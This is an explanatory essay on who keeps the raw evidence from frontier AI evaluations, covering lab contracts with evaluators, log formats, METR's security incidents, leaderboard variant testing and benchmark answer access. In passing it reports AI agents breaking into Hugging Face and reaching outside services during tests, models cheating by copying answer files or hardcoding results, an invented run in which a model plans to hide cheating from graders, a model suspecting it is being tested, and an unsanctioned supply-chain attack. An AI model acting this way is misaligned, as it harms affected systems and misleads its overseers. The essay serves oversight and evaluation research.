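# Who Holds the Raw Evidence from Frontier AI Evaluations, and Why It Matters

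## What evaluation evidence consists of and what it means to hold it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop such models. These companies are known as labs. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-protected computer networks. Labs run many evaluations of their own models, before and after release. Outside organisations called evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, run others, as do government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

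The public mostly sees the results of frontier AI evaluations as numbers. The raw evidence behind them is the stored record of what the model received, wrote and did, before anyone summarised or paraphrased it. The lab usually keeps that record, and outsiders see a selection, a summary or nothing. Who should hold it has been debated since July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

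### One run, taken apart

A transcript is the full record of one model run. Engineers often call it a "log," though *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for any record that comes from using an AI system. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps on their own. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's log as inputs and outputs with a loop of actions between them.

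The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task instructions, any system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and the scaffold's settings. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. The benchmark's makers, the scaffold's builders and the lab may each have written part of the inputs, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received.

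The model then writes some reasoning, its chain of thought, and calls a tool, for instance by typing a command. The tool returns a result or an error message, which becomes part of the input for the next step. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. Runs range from a handful of steps to thousands.

The outputs are the final answer and the scorer's verdict on it. The scorer may be a simple text match, a set of software tests or a second AI model acting as judge. AI judges make mistakes, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to also include the judge's input, grading instructions and decision.

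The evidence also includes metadata: timestamps, error codes, the model's name and version, and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also advises them to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The network warns that without these details, nobody may be able to interpret the logs later.

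For each call to a model, AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect, stores the messages sent, the tools on offer, the settings, the output, any error and the time of completion, according to AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. *Log Files*, a page of AISI's Inspect manual, explains that to save space, the software by default stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. With many providers, it also stores the provider's ID for each request, so that an evaluator can point the provider to a particular one. One run can therefore leave traces on both the tester's machine and the lab's servers.

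The chain of thought is the part that outsiders are most likely to lack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which studied cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests, had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because AISI "did not have full reasoning access" to these OpenAI models. Apollo did read reasoning traces from GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Two outside testers can therefore hold transcripts of the same model, with the reasoning missing from one set.

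A model's written reasoning can matter a good deal. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it could infer that high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly anyway, so the score alone would have looked purely reassuring. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, against 0% in the comparison runs. Sometimes, though, there is no reasoning to read. AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write down, rarely wrote any for the specific action that counted as cheating.

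### From transcript to system card

Most of this material never reaches the public, and the first and largest loss comes with scoring. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a case study in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles, producing 6,390 runs, many with transcripts as long as a novel. Average pass rates reduce those transcripts to nine numbers, which show how often each agent failed but not why. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Such failures can lower the pass rate even when they don't reflect hacking skill.

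Inspect's file format also includes reduced versions of the log for convenience. A full log can be several gigabytes. The summary of the runs keeps the scores but omits their explanations and any images, and it shortens long metadata entries. The header contains only the settings and combined results, so someone who receives just the header has a genuine file from the evaluation but no record of the individual runs.

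The next stage is the internal report, in which the lab's staff decide which evaluations matter and what they mean. Readers of the report do not see the runs that staff chose not to discuss or, very often, the trial and error that came before the final test. Testers usually try many prompts and settings to draw out a model's best performance, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to record what they tried, what they discarded and why. Without those notes, a later reader cannot tell whether the final setup was a fair test of what the model can do.

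Labs publish some internal reports in redacted form, with passages removed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, links to a redacted version of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. A system card is the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and safety, and most readers see nothing beyond it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports a rise from 96.23% to 99.79% in the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Readers cannot tell from the percentage what the remaining 0.21% of attacks achieved. According to the card's change log, OpenAI corrected the scores on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Nobody could have spotted the error from the original figures alone. In an earlier revision, OpenAI removed a comparison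 chart that it considered confusing and added examples of the model's chain of thought, which are raw evidence, though OpenAI selected them.

### Twelve, fifteen or ten per cent

An invented case makes the loss concrete. A lab gives a model 100 hacking tasks. The model passes 12, so the score is 12%.

Now someone reads the transcripts. In 20 of the failed runs, the command-line tool was broken and returned an error on every call, so the model could not have passed. The reader excludes those runs, which leaves 12 passes in 80 tasks, or 15%. In 4 of the 12 passes, she finds that the model copied the answer from a file the test's builders had left behind by mistake. If she counts those as failures, the model has 8 passes in 80, or 10%.

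The arithmetic is right in all three cases, and nobody can choose between the figures from a score sheet with 12 ticks and 88 crosses. They would need the transcripts. Choosing also requires judgement, because she could have excluded the four cheated tasks instead of failing them, which gives 8 in 76, or about 10.5%.

Someone who wanted a particular answer could make only one of the two corrections. Correcting only for the broken tool gives 15%, which makes the model look most capable. Correcting only for the cheating gives 8%, which makes it look safest. A report could include either number without saying anything false. Publishing the evidence that favours a conclusion and withholding the rest is called selective disclosure.

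Human review can change an evaluation result substantially. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model can complete at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

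### Red-team records and incident data

Red-team records differ from ordinary transcripts. They contain the notes, prompts and model outputs produced when people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave. For example, AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. According to OpenAI, the testers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that automatically applied the pattern to a set of malicious requests.

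A full record of that work would contain the attack itself, so the more useful the record is to the people repairing the model, the more useful it is to a criminal. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian industry ministry deals with this by sorting readers into groups. Developers may need the detailed findings, vulnerabilities included. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls. The public should get a description too general for anyone to reconstruct the method. (Confusingly, the ministry calls this kind of withholding "selective disclosure" as well, and recommends it.)

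Incident data are the logs and files that show what happened when a model did something unintended with real effects. AISI describes a case from its own testing in which a hacking task was unsolvable because AISI had misconfigured it. Still looking for a solution, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage and no leak.

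A transcript of such a run records only the commands the model sent and the replies it got. The alert came from a different system, and the outside service may have kept its own records. Incident data tend to be scattered like this among organisations that never agreed to share them. The lab is not always the main holder, either. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other systems rely on.

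### Five powers

Custody of evidence means possessing it and having the power to keep, copy, show or delete it. Access is only permission to read what someone else keeps. Real cases are easier to compare if control over evidence is split into five powers: to record, keep, read, publish and delete it. The table shows the usual arrangement when no special contract, law or court order changes it.

| Power | Lab | Evaluator | Institute | Public |
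|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | All runs on its own systems | Tests it runs itself | Tests it runs itself | Own tests of released models |
| Keep | Yes | Its own logs | Its own logs | Own logs and published files |
| Read | Everything it keeps | Its own logs; chain of thought if the lab allows | Its own logs; chain of thought if the lab allows | Own logs and whatever others publish |
| Publish | What it chooses | Its findings, within its contract with the lab | Its findings, less sensitive details | Own results |
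| Delete | Yes | Its own copies | Its own copies | Own copies |

By default, Inspect writes its logs to a folder on the machine that starts the test, so whoever runs the test normally holds the record. That party can also change it. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that preserves the old value along with the editor's name and reason, but a user can also load a log, alter it and save it again without using that function. "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it," AISI warns in the manual. The warning is about running code from a stranger's log, but it applies equally to evidence. The integrity of a record, meaning that it is complete and unaltered since the events it describes, needs some proof beyond the file itself.

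Evaluators often delete data for innocent reasons. Dubois and colleagues treat removing incomplete runs and personal information as a normal part of preparing logs for analysis, which is sensible when the goal is to measure ability. But someone investigating an incident might want the very run that was removed for being incomplete.

Labs have several reasons for keeping the evidence to themselves. Transcripts can expose trade secrets, such as a model's private instructions or a style of reasoning that a competitor could imitate. A successful run in a dangerous-capability test may contain the dangerous method. Some test material comes from real conversations, as in several evaluations in OpenAI's card for Astra, so sharing it could compromise users' privacy. Logs from a security test can reveal weak points in the systems that hosted it. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret,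 because a test no longer measures a model fairly once the model has trained on it. An evaluator that runs a private test through a lab's servers gives the lab those questions.

Outsiders want the evidence because they have to act on the results. A government deciding how to respond to a new model, or a business deciding whether to give it access to customer accounts, needs to know whether the score measured the intended ability and whether the model did anything alarming during the test. Kirgis and colleagues criticise labs for asking the public to trust benchmark results without evidence, and propose anonymising transcripts and opening them to independent evaluators under controlled access. Governments have not settled on an approach. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the international network agree that evaluators should check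 their results, for example by analysing transcripts, but it lists what information to share as an open question.

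## Contracts for testing unreleased models

An outside evaluator needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased model and must sign a contract on the lab's terms. That contract affects what happens to the transcripts afterwards. The appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains three excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, covering publication, confidentiality and the exceptions to confidentiality.

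OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative". They probably come from at least two contracts, because the tester is the "Supplier" in two of them and the "Receiving Party" or "Researcher" in the other. One evaluator's contract may therefore lack an exception that another's includes.

The excerpts matter most when evaluators run their own tests, because they then produce the transcripts themselves. OpenAI also uses outsiders in ways that leave them with much less evidence. For its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. It ran those experiments itself because few outsiders have the equipment, then shared records of the test runs with reviewers and asked for recommendations. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited experts to try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model helped. Those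 scores record the experts' judgement but not necessarily the conversations they were judging.

### What the clauses provide

Under the publication excerpt, the evaluator may use its "work product" for research, academic publication and education. The excerpt does not define "work product", but the term would naturally cover transcripts, scores, notes and draft reports. Depending on the agreement, the evaluator either retains this right or receives it back from OpenAI through a licence. A licence back makes sense only if OpenAI owns the work, so OpenAI appears to own the notes that some evaluators write when testing its models. Financial auditors, by contrast, generally own their working papers.

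The right covers only non-commercial use, and the evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it, even if it contains nothing confidential. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't list acceptable reasons for a refusal.

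In the post itself, OpenAI describes its review more narrowly, as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. It cites several reports published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. But readers can't tell from these reports how they differ from the drafts, or whether OpenAI has ever blocked a report.

The publication excerpt also defines confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. If an evaluator runs its own hacking test on an unreleased model and works out from the transcripts that the model cheated, both the transcripts and the discovery are OpenAI's confidential information. Whether a model counts as non-public depends on its status on the proposed publication date, not the day of the test, so a release can loosen the restriction.

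The confidentiality excerpt goes further, covering all of the evaluator's work product, whichever model it came from, and whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology and research. It also covers the terms of the agreement, so the evaluator cannot publish its own contract to let readers judge how free it was. The evaluator may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. Taken alone, that restriction would stop it from pooling old transcripts from several labs to study, for example, how cheating has changed over time.

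The exceptions excerpt limits these restrictions. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. The restrictions also do not apply to material in a non-commercial research publication if OpenAI approved it in writing or if it came from a generally available version of OpenAI's technology. Standard exceptions cover information that was already public or that the evaluator already had, received lawfully from someone else, or developed independently. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires.

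### One transcript under these terms

An invented example shows how the three clauses would interact if one contract contained them all. On 1 March 2026, an evaluator tests an unreleased OpenAI model. In one run, the model finds the answer file, copies it and writes in its chain of thought that it should hide this from the graders. The evaluator saves the transcript.

In March, the evaluator's staff can read the transcript, score it and discuss it with OpenAI. They cannot send it to a journalist or another evaluator without permission, or volunteer it to a government institute. The excerpts contain no equivalent limits on OpenAI, which can summarise the test in its system card, leave the incident out or quote a few lines of the transcript.

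OpenAI releases the model on 1 May, and the evaluator wants to publish the transcript that day. If the released version is exactly the one the evaluator tested, the transcript is no longer the output of a non-public model. The evaluator still needs written approval under the publication excerpt, but it could argue under the exceptions excerpt that a result from a generally available version needs no approval. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, perhaps because they come from different contracts.

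If OpenAI releases a later version than the one tested, the transcript stays confidential, because the definition of non-public models covers individual "versions and snapshots". This is a realistic problem. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved partway through development) as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also lets some evaluators test models with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Releasing the public version does not end the confidentiality of transcripts from those tests.

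The evaluator could rerun the test on the released model as an ordinary customer. But the new transcript might not include the chain of thought, and the model might not cheat this time. The evaluator would then have no publishable evidence of what happened in March.

After the two years end on 1 March 2028, the evaluator can disclose the transcript unless it contains a trade secret, which is roughly information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. It would be hard to argue that the model's cheating is a trade secret. OpenAI could make a better case for the chain of thought, since a competitor might learn something from how the model reasons. The excerpts do not name anyone who could settle such a disagreement out of court. They also do not require anyone to keep the transcript for the two years, or to return or destroy it, so the evaluator may have deleted the file long before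 it gains the right to publish it.

A court could order the evaluator to produce the transcript at any point. The evaluator may comply, but it must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and have the material treated as confidential, and it must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception covers only disclosures that the law requires, so an evaluator cannot use it to release the transcript merely because it is worried.

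### Zero data retention

OpenAI gives outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". The post does not define the phrase, but in ordinary commercial use it means that the company running the model does not store the customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing them.

Normally, both the lab and the evaluator can keep a copy of the prompts and responses. With zero data retention, only the evaluator keeps one, so its private questions do not stay on the lab's servers.

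However, if the evaluator's log goes missing or someone alters it, the lab has no second copy to compare it with. The request IDs that Inspect saves would not lead to a stored conversation. A lab that doubts an alarming finding also has to ask the evaluator for the transcript.

Zero data retention also gives the evaluator no right to publish. Under OpenAI's clauses, an evaluator could hold the only copy of a transcript and still need permission to show it to anyone.

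### METR as a keeper of evidence

One objection to leaving transcripts with evaluators is that outside copies might leak. METR has published enough about how it handles labs' information, including its mistakes, to allow some test of this objection.

In February 2026, METR described a policy with six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to "internally siloed". Documents and chat channels are labeled with their level as a prefix. When a lab gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on that evaluation can prompt the model or see its outputs, and METR's evaluation platform enforces this. These researchers also work on a secret copy of METR's code so that colleagues cannot infer anything from their changes.

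New employees get individual training, including mock questioning to practise deflecting awkward questions. The policy warns about easy mistakes, such as confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, which can help an outsider work out by elimination what it does have access to, or betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which staff may have inside knowledge.

These rules protect the labs' secrets, but they also keep most of METR's staff from reading the transcripts behind some of its conclusions. METR also treats its relationships with labs as potentially confidential, so outsiders may not know that an evaluation is under way or that there are transcripts to ask for.

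METR (2026) later disclosed two security incidents. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A login page was supposed to protect the server, but a flaw in the AI-written app silently disabled it. An attacker found the server and got an API key, the password-like code that lets software use a model, by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use many tokens and the key had no spending limit.

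The stolen key worked only for public models, so that incident is less relevant to transcripts than what happened in May. Hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, were systematically probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could give outsiders access to unpublished evaluation data. The viewer's database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive data.

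METR's sensitive category covers transcripts that come from private models or include hidden chains of thought. Its highest category, which the bug did not expose, includes labs' training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR learned about the bug from an independent security researcher and paid them a bounty. METR had taken the faulty service offline early in the attack, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the problem.

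METR believes that nobody took the sensitive data. The attackers interacted with the faulty service in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug. To steal the transcripts, they would also have had to identify the sensitive ones and download them without triggering any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely.

So the objection has some force. A software bug and some misplaced data could have exposed sensitive transcripts, even though METR takes confidentiality seriously enough to rehearse conversations. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and expanded its logging, which a smaller evaluator might not be able to afford. But a near miss at one evaluator doesn't show that outside copies are riskier than the labs' own, and comparing the two would require equally frank accounts from the labs.

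METR also showed its report on the incidents to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response, although the report was about METR's own security rather than anyone's model.

### Standards written by evaluators and by labs

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

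AEF-1 requires that the lab under evaluation did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competing lab holds in it. The checklist includes a question on whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the lab or its direct competitors.

These conditions matter for the evidence because whoever reads the transcripts has a lot of discretion over the score, as in the invented example of the 100 hacking tasks. An evaluator with a reason to please the lab could use that discretion in the lab's favour.

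In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conditions are too weak. The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" about someone who left the lab last month or has a job offer from it. He gives the example of a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic in which one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. He links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered more than the checklist required. This is to METR's credit, but it also supports his point about the checklist. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about recent as well as current ties, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

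He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access. This seems to me his most serious criticism where evidence is concerned.

The lab decides whether to invite an evaluator back, and under terms like OpenAI's it also decides whether the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that objects when the lab withholds a transcript therefore risks not being invited back.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' network, addressed publication in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter concerns evaluators who work inside labs, a newer arrangement with its own agreements. Its more than 100 signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. The terms in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts would not meet either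 condition, because OpenAI must approve publications and the terms of the agreement are confidential.

The labs' documents focus on what a good evaluation report contains. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to describe the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, and their checks for distorted results. These details can considerably change what a score means. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

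OpenAI also wants evaluators to review samples from every assessment for problems such as cheating, and to explain how any confirmed cases affected the score. It gives evaluators access to reasoning traces where they need them to look for deception, and METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5. These practices would make reports easier to check, but the recommended disclosures are subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook does not cover who keeps the transcripts. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), labs have since committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and some have published new principles for outside assessments.

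The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives some idea of practice beyond OpenAI. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The report describes approaches that Forum members use or are considering, which often differ, but does not reproduce any contract terms. It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and says they should sign confidentiality agreements, control access and follow strict rules on handling data. It also says they should show that they can do this before they receive anything sensitive.

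What an assessor needs depends on what they are supposed to find. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing a test's design cannot reveal errors that emerge only while the test is running. It suggests that assessors can repeat important tests, but notes that this may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, which are often hard to get. Even then, frontier models do not behave the same way every time, so although a repeat can show whether a result holds up, assessors need the original transcript to see what the model did the first time.

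The report also warns reviewers to watch for labs that use supportive data and dismiss contradictory findings. A reviewer who receives only the supportive data is unlikely to notice this. The Frontier Model Forum wants comprehensive reporting of results but leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work. It has no rule on how long to keep the underlying records.

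## What stored logs show that published scores do not

Testing a model that is already on sale doesn't require a contract with the lab. Researchers often run public leaderboards and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on released models, and the results shape how customers, investors and journalists rank the labs. These tests produce the same kinds of records as private ones, and somebody still decides how much of those records other people can see.

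### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began as an academic project in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The organisers turn these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports rankings that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model rated d points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their battles, so a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of them.

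*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited the Chatbot Arena leaderboard using data on 2 million battles between 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organisers let some companies test many private variants of a model at once, under aliases, and publish the score of only one. To count the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from university labs.

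Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating includes some error because only a limited number of people vote. If the errors follow a normal curve, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true rating. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is about 46% (1 − 0.977^27).

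The average excess of the best variant, in standard deviations, is the integral of N·x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(N−1) over all x, where N is the number of variants, φ is the normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve below x. The excess is about 2.0 for 27 variants and about 1.5 for 10.

A small experiment by Singh and colleagues helps convert this into points. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about ±21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation of each score is about 11 points.

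| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | Expected excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A user would hardly notice a 22-point difference, but it can change a model's rank. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The researchers also simulated testing more variants, but the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The numbers in the table are smaller and include only the effect of luck.

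The leaderboard's organisers replied publicly within days. They said that any provider could submit models for private testing, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not try. They objected to treating the best variant's score as a statistical fluke, comparing this to complaining that a basketball league's best shooter has a higher percentage than the average player.

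A company that tests 27 variants and releases the one with the best score may really be releasing a better model. Later votes should also reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If a variant's score was 22 points too high after 3,000 votes and the public then cast another 9,000, the excess would shrink to about 5 or 6 points. But by then the company may have announced its launch with the early score. Someone who sees only the winning score cannot tell how much of the lead is luck, because that depends on how many variants the company tested and how the others scored.

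Singh and colleagues counted Meta's variants but did not have their final scores, so they had to run simulations and submit models of their own. The paper's findings on the size of the effect are therefore weaker than its finding that private testing took place. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They learned about the private testing when they contacted the organisers in November 2024 to ask why one of Cohere's models was appearing in so few battles.

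"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena's organisers permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many of these variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Providers could then no longer withhold a result after seeing it.

A lab has the same power when it chooses which benchmarks to put in a system card, and no outside organiser keeps count of the tests it runs. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) observes that recent system cards from the largest developers contain very little about why the developers chose the benchmarks they report, or whether they tested the model on others. It proposes that evaluators register their plans before testing and explain any later changes, as medical researchers already do for drug trials, where companies had often withheld unfavourable results. A registered plan would show that a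 result was missing but would not supply it, and a lab could still run a private trial before deciding what to register.

The prompts that Chatbot Arena collects are valuable, as are the votes. A company that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model, while a provider whose model runs on someone else's servers can often get only the public data or request 20% of the data from its model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's prompts. To test how much such data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other examples. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test whose results closely track the leaderboard's, but made little difference on the other tasks they tested. The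 raw record of a test can therefore help a lab do better on the next round without making its model much better in general.

### Who had the answers to FrontierMath

A lab that has a benchmark's answers as well as its questions has an even greater advantage. This was the concern over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

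Epoch updated its paper around the same time to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong reported that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It said that its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material.

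OpenAI may well have kept that agreement. But a score of 25% looks the same whether the model worked out the answers or had seen them in training, so readers needed to know who had the solutions before they could decide how much to trust the score.

Epoch's remedy was a held-out set, a part of the test whose answers the lab never receives. Epoch clarified in January 2025 that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the questions, while Epoch would keep the solutions and could run its own tests. A model that had memorised answers should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones.

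Epoch made a similar arrangement for Tier 4, a harder set it added in 2025. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the set's 48 problems, and Epoch holds back the other 20. In early 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). Memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern. The held-out problems may have been easier for this model, and with only 20 of them, the standard error on the held-out score is about 11 percentage points. A comparison this small could detect widespread memorisation but might miss a modest advantage.

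A held-out set also doesn't show how a lab got its score. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because of a stronger scaffold, more computing power, or different problems, since OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Outsiders would need the transcripts of OpenAI's run to work out how much each of these differences mattered.

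Having two scores to compare, as with o3, is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Such gaps are difficult to explain because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. Where both developers and outsiders had reported results, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

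### Reading the agents' logs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to publish nearly everything from their evaluations. They ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs containing 2.5 billion tokens, which anyone can download. The logs would fit on an ordinary memory stick, so storage costs are not a good reason to keep only the scores.

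The researchers used Docent, a Transluce tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour the user describes, rather than reading all of the logs themselves. Most of their findings come from 1,634 transcripts on three benchmarks. They then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how often Docent's flags were right but not how much it missed.

Some agents earned points without doing the work. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests web research, an agent found the official answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible-looking result directly into their code to pass the automatic tests.

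Other scores were misleadingly low. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, but problems like the broken tool in the earlier invented example do occur. On AssistantBench, agents had instructions not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed them so strictly that they declined to answer even after finding the right information.

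A score of zero could also hide very different failures. An agent that gives up on a task gets the same score as one that leaks the user's credit card number while attempting it. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which a customer would mind much more than an unfinished booking. A company choosing between two agents with the same score would want to know which one did this.

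The most serious problem was in TAU-bench itself, a customer service benchmark. Its official agent learned from a few worked examples, and the researchers found in the logs that these included actual questions from the benchmark, so the agent had already seen part of the test. By then they had paid for the runs, and they threw the results out. Anyone who used the official agent and kept only the scores would have had no reason to suspect them.

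Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without telling customers. A test repeated a month later may therefore run on a different version, and the stored transcript may be the only evidence left of how the original behaved.

Publishing logs exposes the benchmark's questions and often its answers, and agents had already shown that they could find answers online. The project encrypts the files to keep automated web scrapers from collecting the text, but anyone who wants to read them can get the decryption tool. The project shows that publishing ordinary agent logs takes little effort and is worthwhile. But its nine benchmarks include no cybersecurity tasks, so it doesn't settle what to do with transcripts that contain a working attack.

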